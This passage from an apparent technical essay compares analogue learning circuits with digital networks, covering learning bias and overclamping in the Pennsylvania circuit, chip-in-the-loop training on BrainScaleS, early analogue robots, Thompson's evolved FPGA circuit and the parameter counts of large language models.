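| A simulation of both networks, with 1,000 time steps per training step and 10 operations per element | About 32 billion |

The last two counts differ by a factor of more than 3,000. A better simulation program would reduce the larger count without changing the circuit or what it learned. All three counts are far below 10²⁵, so the choice among them would matter legally only for a vastly larger system.

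Other analogue hardware is easier to fit into these rules. In an in-memory array that only computes weighted sums, each element performs the equivalent of one multiplication and one addition. Rager and Webster expect people to train nanowire devices by physics-aware training, in which a digital computer uses backpropagation to find good settings and the physical system then works without the computer. A regulator could count the digital computer's operations in the usual way. Hardware that adjusts itself is the hardest to fit into the rules, because no processor calculates the updates.

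The Commission can also designate a model as covered by the EU Act on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, benchmark results or number of users, and it can amend the thresholds as technology changes. But officials would have to know that the model existed, which is less likely if people can build it cheaply outside large data centres.

### The facts on which the two cases depend

Hinton could be right, and so could Rager and Webster, since a machine can be both unable to share its weights and hard to interpret. To decide which hardware is safer overall, we would need to know how much dangerous abilities depend on merging what many machines learn. If those abilities require thousands of times more experience than one machine can gather, hardware that prevents merging would be a real barrier. But speed might make up for the lack of copies. The neurons in BrainScaleS-2 already run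 far faster than biological ones, so a much larger machine of that kind might gather the experience by itself, if people could supply the data fast enough.

Rager and Webster's case depends more on manufacturing. Self-assembled networks would have to become trainable at large scale and cheap to make without specialist equipment. Neither had happened by 2023. If the networks remain limited to small sensors, they could be very common and hard to interpret but not capable enough to pose the risks that concern Rager and Webster.

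Both cases also depend on how accurately people can read and transfer what an analogue device has learned. If they can do this well, auditors could examine the device more easily, which would weaken Rager and Webster's objection. But its owner could also copy it and combine its learning with that of other devices, which would weaken Hinton's reason for thinking analogue hardware safer.

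## Whether imperfect components change what is learned

The components of a self-adjusting circuit don't carry out its learning rule exactly. Each element should stop changing once its free and clamped voltages agree, but its update circuit keeps adding or draining a little charge. This systematic error, called learning bias, keeps pushing the stored value in one direction. The 32-element Pennsylvania circuit has more adjustable elements than its tasks need, so many combinations of gate voltages give the same output, and the learning rule doesn't stop the bias from moving the circuit from one to another. In their 2024 paper on the circuit, Dillavou and colleagues reported that after more than a second of learning, many gate voltages had often reached extreme values, although the circuit could still solve its tasks.

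### Training one circuit on two tasks

The same group later studied this bias directly in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks* (Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues, 2026). They trained the circuit on two tasks in alternation, each for half of a fixed period, until its behaviour settled into a pattern. In one experiment, the tasks were the two halves of a classification problem, with a target output of +63 millivolts for one class of inputs and −63 for the other. In a simpler experiment, each task was a single input with a single correct output. An ideal circuit would reach gate voltages that solved both tasks and stay at them, however long the period.

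When the researchers alternated between the two tasks with a period of 0.2 seconds, the real circuit's errors stayed roughly constant. With a period of 3 seconds, the error on each task fell while they trained the circuit on it and rose while they trained it on the other. This repeated indefinitely, a pattern that physicists call a limit cycle. The distance between the gate voltages at one task switch and the next grew in proportion to the period over a wide range, then levelled off.

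To see the cycles in detail, they built a circuit with two adjustable elements and one fixed one, so that they could plot both gate voltages on a two-axis graph. A task with one input and one target has a line of solutions on this graph, just as any two conductances in a ratio of three to one solved the earlier two-element example. Two tasks give two lines, and only the point where they cross solves both. In one pair of tasks, the first target was 0.31 volts for an input of 0.435 volts, and the second was 0.14 volts for an input of 0.02 volts.

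The circuit never settled at the crossing point. After each switch, the gate voltages moved quickly to the new task's line and then slowly along it, tracing a path shaped like a bow tie. Longer periods made the bow tie larger until a gate voltage reached its upper limit, after which extra training time made no difference.

### Evidence for bias over noise

The paths were smooth, and the circuit ended up on the same path from any starting point, even when it started at or passed through the crossing point. Noise would have pushed the circuit differently on each run. It would also have moved the circuit more slowly over long periods, because random steps partly cancel. A value that typically wanders 0.1 volts in one second wanders about 1 volt in 100 seconds, whereas a constant push of 0.1 volts per second moves it 10 volts. The measured distance grew in proportion to time, as it would under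 a constant push.

A limit cycle alone would not prove bias, because even an ideal circuit will cycle if no setting solves both tasks. Each task pulls the circuit away from the other's solution. Dillavou and colleagues also tested a pair of tasks like this, and in their model, part of the error came from the conflict between the tasks and part from bias. The compatible tasks are better evidence of bias, because an ideal circuit would have stopped cycling on them.

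The researchers then estimated how much each flaw contributed to the bias. The free and clamped copies of the network, which should have matched, differed by about 1 millivolt, which would shift a gate voltage by about 0.275 volts per second. Errors in measuring the voltage drops had an effect of similar size. The main source was probably the multiplier chip in each element, whose output can be off by about 5 millivolts. That would shift the gate voltage by 2.3 volts per second, close to the bias they measured. The direction of the shift varies between elements, so a designer can't correct for it in advance.

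By the same calculation, the learning rule produces a change of 2.3 volts per second when the free and clamped voltage drops are 100 and 108 millivolts. When the two drops are closer than that, the flaw in an element's multiplier affects how the element changes more than the task does.

### A pull towards the solution and a constant push

The group's model describes the circuit near a solution with one equation:

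dG/dt = −M(G − G\*) + B.

Here G is the list of gate voltages, G\* is a solution, M gives the strength of the pull back towards the solution in each direction, and B is the bias. With one gate voltage, a pull of 2 per second and a bias of 0.01 volts per second, the equation becomes

dG/dt = −2(G − G\*) + 0.01.

The value stops changing when the two terms cancel, 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 volts from the solution, and further training will not bring it closer. In a direction with no pull, only the bias acts, so the value drifts 0.01 × 100 = 1 volt in 100 seconds. The real bias is much larger. At 2 volts per second, a gate voltage could cross a 5-volt range in 2.5 seconds of learning.

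This drift doesn't affect the current task, because every point along the line gives the right output for it. It can still ruin the other task. Suppose that a circuit with gate voltages x and y solves task A whenever x + y = 6 volts and task B whenever x = y, so that only x = y = 3 solves both. The bias pushes x up by 0.3 volts per second and y up by 0.1. During training on A, the pull cancels any movement away from A's line, and the remaining bias raises x and lowers y by 0.1 volts per second. During training on B, it raises both by 0.2 volts per second. If the trainer switches tasks every five seconds and the pull acts almost at once, the circuit goes through this cycle:

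| Moment | x | y | Error on A (x + y − 6) | Error on B (x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 V | 3.0 V | 0 | 0 |
| After 5 s on A | 3.5 V | 2.5 V | 0 | 1.0 V |
| After 5 s on B | 4.0 V | 4.0 V | 2.0 V | 0 |
| After 5 s on A | 3.5 V | 2.5 V | 0 | 1.0 V |

At each switch, the pull moves the circuit back through the shared solution, and the bias then moves it away again. Switching every tenth of a second would keep the errors to 0.02 and 0.04 volts, which is why short periods gave better results in the experiments. In the real circuit the pull takes time to act, so some error remains no matter how fast the switching is.

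The model predicted the small circuit's errors and the distances between switches closely, but it was less accurate about the shape of the loops. It treats the bias as constant, whereas the real bias varies with the voltages in the circuit. The agreement is not fully independent evidence for the model. The researchers fitted no parameters to the error curves, but they calculated the bias from the observed drift and, for the incompatible tasks, from the cycles themselves. Adding a resistor to one element provided a useful check. It changed the measured bias in the two elements from 2.9 and 4.7 volts per second to −0.3 and 2.0, and the model still predicted the errors well, although one of the targets had changed too.

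### Forgetting in digital networks and drift in brains

Digital networks can also lose an old task while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The updates for the new task are calculated without regard to the old one, so they may change weights that the old task relied on. Dillavou and colleagues see a resemblance between this and the circuit's forgetting, but they attribute the circuit's forgetting to physical imperfection, not to the training schedule alone.

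The comparison fails once the new task has been learned. A digital network with no error left on the new task has no gradient, so ordinary gradient descent stops changing its weights and it stops forgetting. In the circuit, the error on the old task kept changing after the error on the new one had levelled off. Alternating between compatible tasks also has a different result. In the group's model without bias, the gate voltages zigzag between the two lines until they reach the crossing point, but with bias they get stuck in a cycle.

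Digital networks can also drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) finds that simulated networks can move among equally good solutions just because learning from one example at a time makes their updates noisy.

Another comparison is representational drift in the brain. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes this as a change in neurons' responses when experimental conditions stay the same, and distinguishes it from changes in performance. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) cites examples from several brain areas, including one that processes smells, where the responses to an odour changed but identification of the odour remained stable. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) explains how the internal layer of a simple network can change without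 affecting what the network does. A decoder fitted to that layer's original activity soon became inaccurate as the network drifted from one solution to another.

As in representational drift, the circuit's internal settings change while its output for the current task stays the same. But its performance on the other task gets worse, so the experiment as a whole doesn't fit the definition. Neuroscientists also usually measure the activity of neurons, whereas the Pennsylvania group tracked stored values, which are more like the strengths of synapses.

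The causes of drift may differ too. The circuit's drift comes mostly from a steady push, whereas the cause in brains is unsettled. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) lists hypotheses including noisy changes in synapses, the temporary loss of neurons or connections, and fluctuations in how easily neurons fire. In the model in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, random changes in synapses build up along the set of solutions and are cancelled in other directions. The circuit's drift follows the same pattern, but its gate voltages don't change at random.

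### Overclamping

In standard training, the nudge is proportional to the error, so the learning signal fades as the circuit improves, while the bias stays the same. The Pennsylvania group's remedy, overclamping, keeps the nudge at a fixed size and shortens the learning time instead:

clamped output = free output ± fixed nudge

learning time = constant × size of the error.

The sign of the nudge depends on whether the output is too low or too high. To see why this helps, suppose the learning signal changes a gate voltage by 10 volts per second when the error is 100 millivolts, and the bias is 2 volts per second.

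| Error and method | Learning time | Change due to signal | Change due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mV, either method | 100 µs | 1,000 µV | 200 µV |
| 10 mV, standard nudge | 100 µs | 100 µV | 200 µV |
| 10 mV, overclamping | 10 µs | 100 µV | 20 µV |

At an error of 10 millivolts, the bias is twice as strong as the signal in standard training but only a fifth as strong with overclamping, which strengthens the signal and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers also kept the total learning time per cycle roughly constant by lengthening every step as the average error fell. This gives the signal and the bias more time in the same proportion, so with overclamping the signal remains stronger than the bias.

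Dillavou and colleagues compared standard training with overclamping by training the 32-element circuit to divide eight points arranged in a circle into two classes. They used circles of five sizes and eight dividing lines for each. Standard training worked passably when the points were far apart, but accuracy fell quickly as the circle shrank. Overclamping classified every point correctly and produced sharper boundaries. The small targets of 18 millivolts favoured overclamping, because standard training needs larger targets to produce a usable signal. The test shows that overclamping makes the circuit more precise. But training alternated between the classes every 100 microseconds, so the test doesn't show whether the circuit would retain one task through several seconds of training on another.

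*Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence of precision. Its circuit reproduced a pattern known from digital networks, in which the error on new data rises and then falls again as the number of adjustable parameters grows relative to the amount of training data. The second fall appeared only with overclamping. Without overclamping, the training error was more than 2,000 times higher, but that ratio exaggerates the benefit because the targets were also larger, at about 11 millivolts instead of 2.3. If errors grow in proportion to the targets, that difference alone would raise a squared error about 23-fold.

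With overclamping, the supervising equipment must also read the output at each step, work out the sign and size of the error, use them to set how long all the elements learn from the example, and keep a running average of the errors. It still sends every element the same timing signal, so this work doesn't increase with the number of elements, and no processor calculates the change to each one.

The group saw no problems from the less accurate gradient that a large nudge produces, but has not tested overclamping in larger circuits. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated larger circuits with a related method in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*. This method applies a nudge of fixed size and skips the update when the right answer leads by a set margin. When they added device mismatch and measurement noise, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 95.3 per cent on a radar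 task (147 transistors) and from 98.1 to 96.9 per cent on handwritten digits (1,247 transistors). The networks with noise needed twice as much training on the digits.

These results are encouraging about mismatch and noise but provide little evidence about the bias in the Pennsylvania circuit. Pandey and colleagues gave the free and clamped copies different transistors, which produces some bias, but their program calculated each update exactly, so it left out the multiplier error that the Pennsylvania group considers the main source of bias.

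### Training with the chip in the loop

Engineers at Heidelberg handled imperfect components differently on the BrainScaleS machines. In *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues first trained a network in software to recognise five handwritten digits, then transferred its weights to the hardware. Even after calibration, some properties of the neurons still varied by about 10 per cent. Accuracy dropped after the transfer because the physical neurons responded differently from the simulated ones and varied between trials (*The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System*, 2020).

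The researchers then continued training with the chip in the loop. At each step, the chip processed the images and a digital computer recorded its activity. The computer then calculated new weights using backpropagation in an approximate software model and sent them back to the chip. After dozens of these steps, accuracy was close to that of the software network.

This works because the measured activity already includes the effects of the flaws. If a neuron fires too weakly, the resulting error appears in the output, and the computer adjusts the weights to reduce it. The software model only has to indicate roughly which way each weight should move. *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) says that training in the loop can replace calibration for some parameters.

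Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, applied the method to BrainScaleS-2, feeding the measured voltages of its neurons into the software model. On small images of handwritten digits, the chip reached 97.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.5 per cent for the same network in software. With extra measures to prevent overfitting, accuracy rose to 97.6 per cent on the chip and 98.0 per cent in software.

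These results count against the Pennsylvania group's strongest argument for local learning. Dillavou and colleagues estimate that training their circuit through a digital model would require the model to be accurate to about 0.1 per cent. That may be true if the model has to predict the output, but chip-in-the-loop training measures the output and uses the model only to choose the direction of the updates. Schmitt and colleagues found that these updates needed to follow the gradient only approximately. But their network had about 3,700 connections, so the result doesn't show how well a rough model would work for a much larger network.

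Training in the loop requires digital equipment. To train BrainScaleS-2, Cramer and colleagues digitised the voltages of 256 neurons every 1.7 microseconds, producing 1.2 billion bits per second, and a conventional computer calculated every weight change. Overclamping needs only the network's outputs and no model of the network, but flaws in its learning mechanism, such as errors in an analogue multiplier, can affect the weight changes. Training in the loop avoids those errors because the computer calculates the weight changes digitally, so it only has to correct for flaws in how the chip responds.

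### A reducible error that affects which solution a circuit finds

The experiments support treating imperfection as an error that engineers can reduce, not as a different kind of learning. Adding a constant term to the ordinary learning rule explains most of the circuit's odd behaviour, and a program can include the same term. Bias also impairs digital networks. Dillavou and colleagues cite work in which researchers deliberately biased the updates of digital networks, which usually kept them from reaching acceptable accuracy. When the Pennsylvania group reduced the effect of bias with overclamping, their circuit behaved more like a digital network.

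The bias can still affect what a circuit learns, because it helps determine which of many equally good solutions the circuit reaches. These solutions agree on the training examples but may give different answers to new inputs. Two circuits built to the same design and trained on the same data could therefore respond differently to inputs that were not in the training data.

It is unknown whether this makes a circuit better or worse at handling new inputs. Dillavou and colleagues suggest that a little bias might help, since a uniform push towards zero can reduce overfitting in digital networks. A BrainScaleS-2 result fits the idea that imperfect hardware can help. On a speech test, the chip scored 76.2 per cent on new recordings and the software version 71.2 per cent, even though the software had learned its training set perfectly. But varying the training data nearly closed the gap, with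 scores of 80.6 and 79.9 per cent. The comparison also doesn't separate the chip's flaws from other differences, such as its coarser weights.

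## Whether continuous response gives simple circuits behaviour that programs lack

Some engineers say that an analogue circuit wired directly to sensors and motors, even one that does not learn, responds to its surroundings in a way that a step-by-step program does not. Bains (1999) gives the usual reason in *Light Constructions*. Everything in an analogue circuit is coupled, so each movement depends on all the sensor signals, whereas in a digital computer each bit is independent of its neighbours and a programmer specifies every operation.

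The robots that people cite as evidence have very few parts. Much of the variety in their behaviour comes from a feedback loop in which the motors move the robot, the movement changes the signals from its sensors, and those signals change what the motors do.

### Walter's tortoises

In 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press Elmer and Elsie, two small wheeled robots he had built to test whether complex behaviour might depend less on the number of brain cells than on how richly they connect. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* quotes Walter's estimate that the number of ways to connect 1,000 cells has about 300,000 digits. A number of that size results if each of the roughly one million possible one-way links between the cells can be present or absent.

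Walter (1953), in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, described each tortoise as having "two receptors, two nerve cells, two effectors". The receptors were a photocell and a touch contact under the shell. The "nerve cells" were two valves (vacuum tubes used as amplifiers), each operating a relay, which is an electrically controlled switch. The effectors were a driving motor and a steering motor. The photocell turned with the front wheel, so it always faced the way the tortoise was heading. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) traces what the relays did in each situation:

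| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Loops across the floor, scanning |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touched | Alternates | Alternates | Half, then full | Full, then half | Pushes and turns until free |

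A touch on the tortoise's shell connected the output of the second valve back to the input of the first. This turned the amplifier into an oscillator that switched the relays about once a second. While the amplifier oscillated, the tortoise did not respond to light. If light obstacles stood between the tortoise and a lamp, it pushed them aside on its way and sometimes left them lined up against a wall, though no part of the circuit was designed for tidying.

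Walter also placed a tortoise midway between two equal lamps. Its rotating photocell faced one lamp before the other, so the tortoise went to one, veered away when the light became too bright, and could then go to the other. Walter called this free will, in the sense of unpredictability.

The tortoises did not learn. After a collision, the oscillation continued briefly and delayed the response to light by about a second, but the tortoise kept no other record of it. Walter built a separate circuit for learning, called CORA, the "conditioned reflex analogue".

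The tortoises are also weak evidence for the importance of continuous signals, because the relays gave the motors only three combinations of speeds. A program with two light thresholds and a timer could issue the same commands. The circuit's one graded response came from a capacitor between the valves. The capacitor made the effect of a faint light fade, so the tortoise approached a distant lamp in short bursts that grew longer as it got closer. A program could do this by comparing each light reading with a running average of earlier ones.

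### Braitenberg's vehicles

Walter thought that a tortoise with two photocells would follow a beam better but explore less. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg explored two-sensor designs in his book *Vehicles* (1984), a series of thought experiments. The simplest vehicle in the book has one sensor and one motor, but the next few have a light sensor and a driven wheel on either side. Suppose that a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor gives 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Each sensor either sets the speed of a wheel or subtracts from a normal speed of 1:

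| Wiring | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side, speeds the wheel up | 0.6 | 0.4 | Turns away from the lamp | Coward |
| Crossed, speeds the wheel up | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp and accelerates | Aggressive |
| Same side, slows the wheel down | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp and stops near it | Loving |
| Crossed, slows the wheel down | 0.6 | 0.4 | Slows near the lamp, then turns away | Explorer |

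These four vehicles have no memory and do not learn. Some later ones in the book learn by a local rule, in which the resistance of an imaginary wire falls when the two parts it connects are active together.

The wheel speeds of Braitenberg's vehicles vary continuously, unlike those of the tortoises, but the four vehicles behave differently because of their wiring and the sign of each connection. A program that subtracts one number from another and sends the result to a motor would produce the same four patterns of behaviour.

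### How a ring of delays makes a robot walk

Mark Tilden's robots make a better case for continuous response. Tilden developed an approach called BEAM at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Robohub's *BEAM Robotics with Mark Tilden* (2012) expands the name as biology, electronics, aesthetics and mechanics. His walking machines used a few dozen transistors and no processor. His patent, *Adaptive robotic nervous systems and control circuits therefor*, describes the basic stage as an inverter, a capacitor and a voltage threshold. An inverter outputs a low signal when its input is high, and a high signal when its input is low.

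Suppose that a stage has a 0.1-microfarad capacitor at its input and a 1-megohm resistor from there to ground. When the previous stage's output jumps from 0 to 5 volts, the jump passes through the capacitor and the input rises to 5 volts. Charge then leaks through the resistor, and the input falls as

V = 5 × e^(−t/RC), where RC = 1,000,000 Ω × 0.0000001 F = 0.1 s.

After 0.1 seconds the input has fallen to 1.84 volts. If the inverter switches at that level, its output stays low for 0.1 seconds and then jumps up, which starts the next stage. With a threshold of 2.5 volts, the delay would be 0.069 seconds.

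Four of these stages in a ring pass a pulse round every 0.4 seconds. A simple four-legged walker could have one motor that swings the front legs and another that swings the rear legs. Stages 1 and 3 drive the front motor in opposite directions, and stages 2 and 4 do the same for the rear motor:

| Time | Active stage | Front legs | Rear legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 s | 1 | Swing left | Still |
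| 0.1–0.2 s | 2 | Still | Swing left |
| 0.2–0.3 s | 3 | Swing right | Still |
| 0.3–0.4 s | 4 | Still | Swing right |

Suppose a touch sensor connects a second 1-megohm resistor in parallel with the one in stage 3. This halves the resistance, so stage 3 lasts 0.05 seconds. The front legs then swing right for half as long as they swing left, and the robot turns, although no part of the circuit represents "turn".

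Biologists' models use similar delays. *Modeling Small Oscillating Biological Networks in Analog VLSI* describes a chip that copies small rhythm-generating networks of neurons and gets most of its delay from resistor-capacitor stages. In *Controller for a four legged walking machine*, Still and Tilden controlled a robot with a ring of coupled oscillators and no software. They recorded two gaits, depending on the controller's state.

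Tilden's best-known walker, Lobster, had 68 transistors. *Details wanted for Hosslacher/Tilden Control Core* (Klang, 1996) lists 12 in the core that produced the rhythm, 16 in a second network and 40 to drive the motors. *Theoretical Foundations for Nervous Nets and the Design of Living Machines* (Hasslacher and Tilden, 1995) describes a related robot, Walkman, with an eight-transistor core, seven sensors and three "gaits" (stop, walk and dig).

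Bains reports that Lobster had six gaits, avoided obstacles and could "learn to walk" in three seconds from a cold start. But Bains adds that these machines contained no knowledge of the world and had no way to acquire any. "Settling" is a better word for what happened in those three seconds, because the pulses and the legs affect each other until they reach a stable rhythm. Tilden has called this "annealing" rather than learning.

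Tilden's group also sent several types of robot to find unexploded shells and bombs at a proving ground in the Arizona desert. The robots detected and gathered some of the munitions but, according to Bains, tended not to last long.

### What a microcontroller copy could get wrong

A microcontroller, a small computer on one chip, can imitate the ring with a few lines of code. It stores the active stage's voltage as a number and multiplies it by 0.990 every millisecond. After about 100 multiplications the number falls from 5 to 1.84, and the program starts the next stage. If the touch sensor closes during stage 3, the program multiplies by 0.980 instead. The general argument that a program can simulate a noisy circuit suggests that a program can copy the ring as closely as anyone likes, but this one could differ from it in three ways.

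Sampling could make the program miss brief events. If the touch contact closes for 0.2 milliseconds and the program checks it once a millisecond, it will miss four out of five such contacts. An analogue circuit could respond to all of them, though a very brief contact would hardly change the charge on the capacitor. Faster sampling, or a small circuit that holds the signal until the program reads it, would solve the problem.

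Delay matters more because the program is part of a loop. Suppose that a robot steers towards a lamp at a rate proportional to its error, so that an error of 10 degrees makes it turn at 50 degrees per second. If it acts on readings that are τ seconds old, its error θ follows

dθ/dt = −5θ(t − τ).

With a delay below about 0.07 seconds, the robot settles without overshooting. Between 0.07 and 0.31 seconds it overshoots but still settles, and with a longer delay it swings further each time until its motors reach their limits. A slow program could therefore make a robot that approaches a lamp weave from side to side. A delay of 1 millisecond would have almost no effect, and analogue circuits have delays too. Each stage of the ring lasts 100 times as long as the program's sampling interval.

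Modelling error is the most serious of the three. Bains says that in Tilden's robots, force on a limb feeds back into the circuit that drives the limb. A program that copies only the ring's timing would keep the same rhythm when a leg got stuck. To respond as the circuit does, the program would need to measure the load on each motor and include a rule for how the load changes the delays.

The tortoise's battery is another example. Walter expected a run-down battery to weaken the amplifiers, so that the tortoise would stop avoiding the bright lamp in its hutch and go in to recharge. A program modelled on the circuit's behaviour with a full battery would omit this effect, but a programmer who knew about it could add a voltage reading and one more rule. The circuit may not have behaved as Walter expected. Holland found no record of a complete recharging cycle, and *Grey Walter's Tortoises* says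 that neither a restored tortoise nor the later replicas completed one.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

A circuit can depend on physical effects that nobody has modelled. In the clearest example, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a digital chip whose cells can perform different logic functions and connect in different ways. Thompson wanted a circuit that gave a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. The chip had no clock and no external components to time the signal. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasted 1 or 0.1 milliseconds.

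Thompson used a genetic algorithm to produce the circuit rather than designing it himself. The algorithm keeps the better of many candidate designs and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering them. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that set up a 10-by-10 block of cells. A computer loaded 50 designs in turn onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored each design by how much its average output differed between the tones. After two to three weeks and about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The search took place on the computer and the final settings were fixed, so the chip itself did not learn.

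Logic gates are amplifiers made from a few transistors, and a clock normally gives them time to settle at one or zero before anything uses their output. Without a clock, the search could use everything the transistors did in between. Several tests showed that the result depended on the physics of that chip:

- Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered, and some of those had no connected path through which they could affect the output. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.
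- He warmed the chip with a light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked over the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution. At 43.0°C its output for the 10 kHz tone was no longer steady, and at 23.5°C the same was true for the 1 kHz tone.
- He loaded the design onto a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another design from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

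In later work, the circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type. Neither a digital simulation nor a version built from separate components ever reproduced its behaviour. Engineers found no activity in the circuit while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. They suspected that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging but could not confirm it.

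These results show that a complete list of a chip's digital settings can leave out something its behaviour depends on. They don't show that programs can't do the same task, since a microcontroller can tell the two tones apart by timing the input. The simulation failed because it did not include the unknown effect. Thompson expected that evolving a circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures would favour designs that did not depend on one chip's quirks.

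### A simulated circuit that learns from reward

*Physical Reinforcement Learning* adapts the Pennsylvania group's self-adjusting circuits to learn while acting. In reinforcement learning, the learner receives rewards for its actions but is never told which action is right. Sam Dillavou and Shruti Mishra ran the experiments on a digital simulation of the circuit.

They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. In their first task there were four situations and four actions. Input voltages represented the situation, and each of four output voltages represented the estimated value of one action. After each action, the network's training target for that action was

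target = reward + 0.5 × (highest output in the new situation − average output in the new situation).

Suppose the reward is 0.20 and the outputs in the new situation are 0.30, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50. The target is 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.25. If the chosen action's output had been 0.35, it would be clamped at 0.34, one-tenth of the way to the target. The other three outputs have to be clamped at their existing values, because a change anywhere in the network can affect all of them.

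The network ended with the best of the 256 possible strategies in eight of ten trials of 100,000 steps, and came close in the other two. A 44-element network then learned to move around a 3-by-3 grid with a large reward in one corner. It found an optimal strategy in eight of ten trials of 300,000 steps.

The network relied on external control to pick the action with the highest output, or occasionally a random one. The external control also had to store the previous situation and apply it again for the update, because the situation had already changed by the time the target was known. Dillavou and Mishra say that more advanced methods, such as replaying stored experiences, would need much more control hardware.

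A program produced these results, so they can't be evidence of behaviour that programs lack. They suggest that a real circuit might learn this way, but learning bias could interfere. In the grid task, the rewards that guided the network towards the corner were 5,000 times smaller than the main one, and flaws in real components might hide such a weak signal. A physical circuit could also have goals that make little sense in a simulation, such as adjusting its resistances to use less power, but these concern how efficiently the circuit runs more than the actions it can choose.

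### What lifelike behaviour shows

Braitenberg used what he called the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention to explain why simple machines impress people. Inventing a machine that behaves in a certain way is easier than working out a machine's mechanism by watching it, and people who try to work it out tend to imagine a mechanism more complicated than the real one. The vehicle's path depends on the lamp, the floor and the starting position as well as the wiring, but an observer sees only the path and can easily attribute all of it to the vehicle.

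The tortoises' "mirror dance" is a good example. Walter had given each tortoise a small bulb that was lit only while the steering motor was running, just to show when the motor was on. In front of a mirror, the bulb's reflection stopped the steering, which turned off the bulb. The reflection then disappeared, so the steering and the bulb came back on. Walter wrote that if an animal flickered and jigged like this, a biologist would be justified in attributing self-recognition to it.

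Even the observation of the mirror dance is uncertain. Holland examined a long-exposure photograph of Elsie at a mirror, with a candle on her back to trace her path. The path doesn't match Walter's drawing of the dance. It looks more like Elsie repeatedly approached the reflected light and bumped into the glass. Holland also found that part of a 1950 BBC newsreel about the tortoises ran at double speed, and that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering for her straight run into the hutch.

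Similar caution applies to the 64 "moods" that Bains reports for Lobster. Six on-off signals have 64 combinations, so 64 recognisable patterns don't require 64 mechanisms. Braitenberg's point applies equally to programs and analogue circuits, and it means that lifelike movement alone is poor evidence of what produces it. Whether behaviour can be evidence of consciousness is a separate question.

### The matched-controller test

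To find out what the hardware contributes, researchers would need to test one robot with an analogue controller and a digital one, keeping everything else the same, including the body, sensors, motors, battery and total weight. They could use the two-motor walker, controlled either by its ring of four stages or by a microcontroller that runs the ring's equations, including the effects of motor load and battery voltage. With each controller, the robot would cross a floor with obstacles to reach a lamp, starting from the same set of positions. Because noise makes every run different, the researchers would compare the distributions of paths, times and collisions. Anyone judging how lifelike the robot looked should not know which controller it was using.

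The test should include several copies of the analogue ring, since mismatch might make two copies differ as much as either differs from the program. It should also vary the program's sampling interval, say from 1 to 100 milliseconds. If the robot behaved the same with the program as with the ring at 1 millisecond but not at 100, the difference would be due to speed. If it responded differently only when a leg got stuck, the likely cause would be the model of the motor load.

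None of the robot experiments described here included this comparison. Tilden came closest with his commercial toys. According to Robohub, just 28 transistors control his humanoid toy RoboSapien, but Tilden has said that his commercial robots use digital controllers. He built analogue prototypes, and his engineers recorded their movements for digital chips to play back. The copies kept enough of the prototypes' adaptive behaviour for his purposes, but not all of it. This doesn't settle the question, because the chips played back recorded movements instead of running the circuits' equations with live sensor readings.

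Bains describes another near match, the design of a small Swedish satellite called Hugin. Its main controller would read light sensors through a digital converter. An analogue circuit using the same sensors could take over and keep the satellite pointing at the sun, but this circuit was designed as a backup and wasn't meant to copy the main controller's method.

A test could also give both controllers the same power or number of transistors. The analogue ring might then do better, because a microcontroller needs thousands of transistors before it can run any program. That would be an advantage for a cheap robot, but it would not mean the ring could do something a program could not. That would require the ring's behaviour to stay different however fast the program sampled and however accurately it modelled the circuit and the robot's body.

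## How far a small analogue circuit can be compared with a large digital model

Researchers can test an analogue ring against a microcontroller because both can drive the same robot. But the Pennsylvania circuit and a large language model have no task in common, and they differ in size. The circuit has 32 adjustable elements. The largest transistor circuit of this kind that Pandey and colleagues simulated has 13,664. The language model Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, according to its developer, Mistral (2026). That is about 77 million times as many as the simulated circuit and 33 billion times as many as the physical one.

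These ratios are a poor guide to how the systems compare, because even digital models with the same number of parameters can differ in ability.

### Why a parameter is not a common unit

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which are used for any one piece of text. It uses 52 billion parameters at a time, about 5 per cent of its total. Kimi K3, a larger model of the same type, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Each model therefore has two parameter counts, total and active, which differ by a factor of 20 or more.

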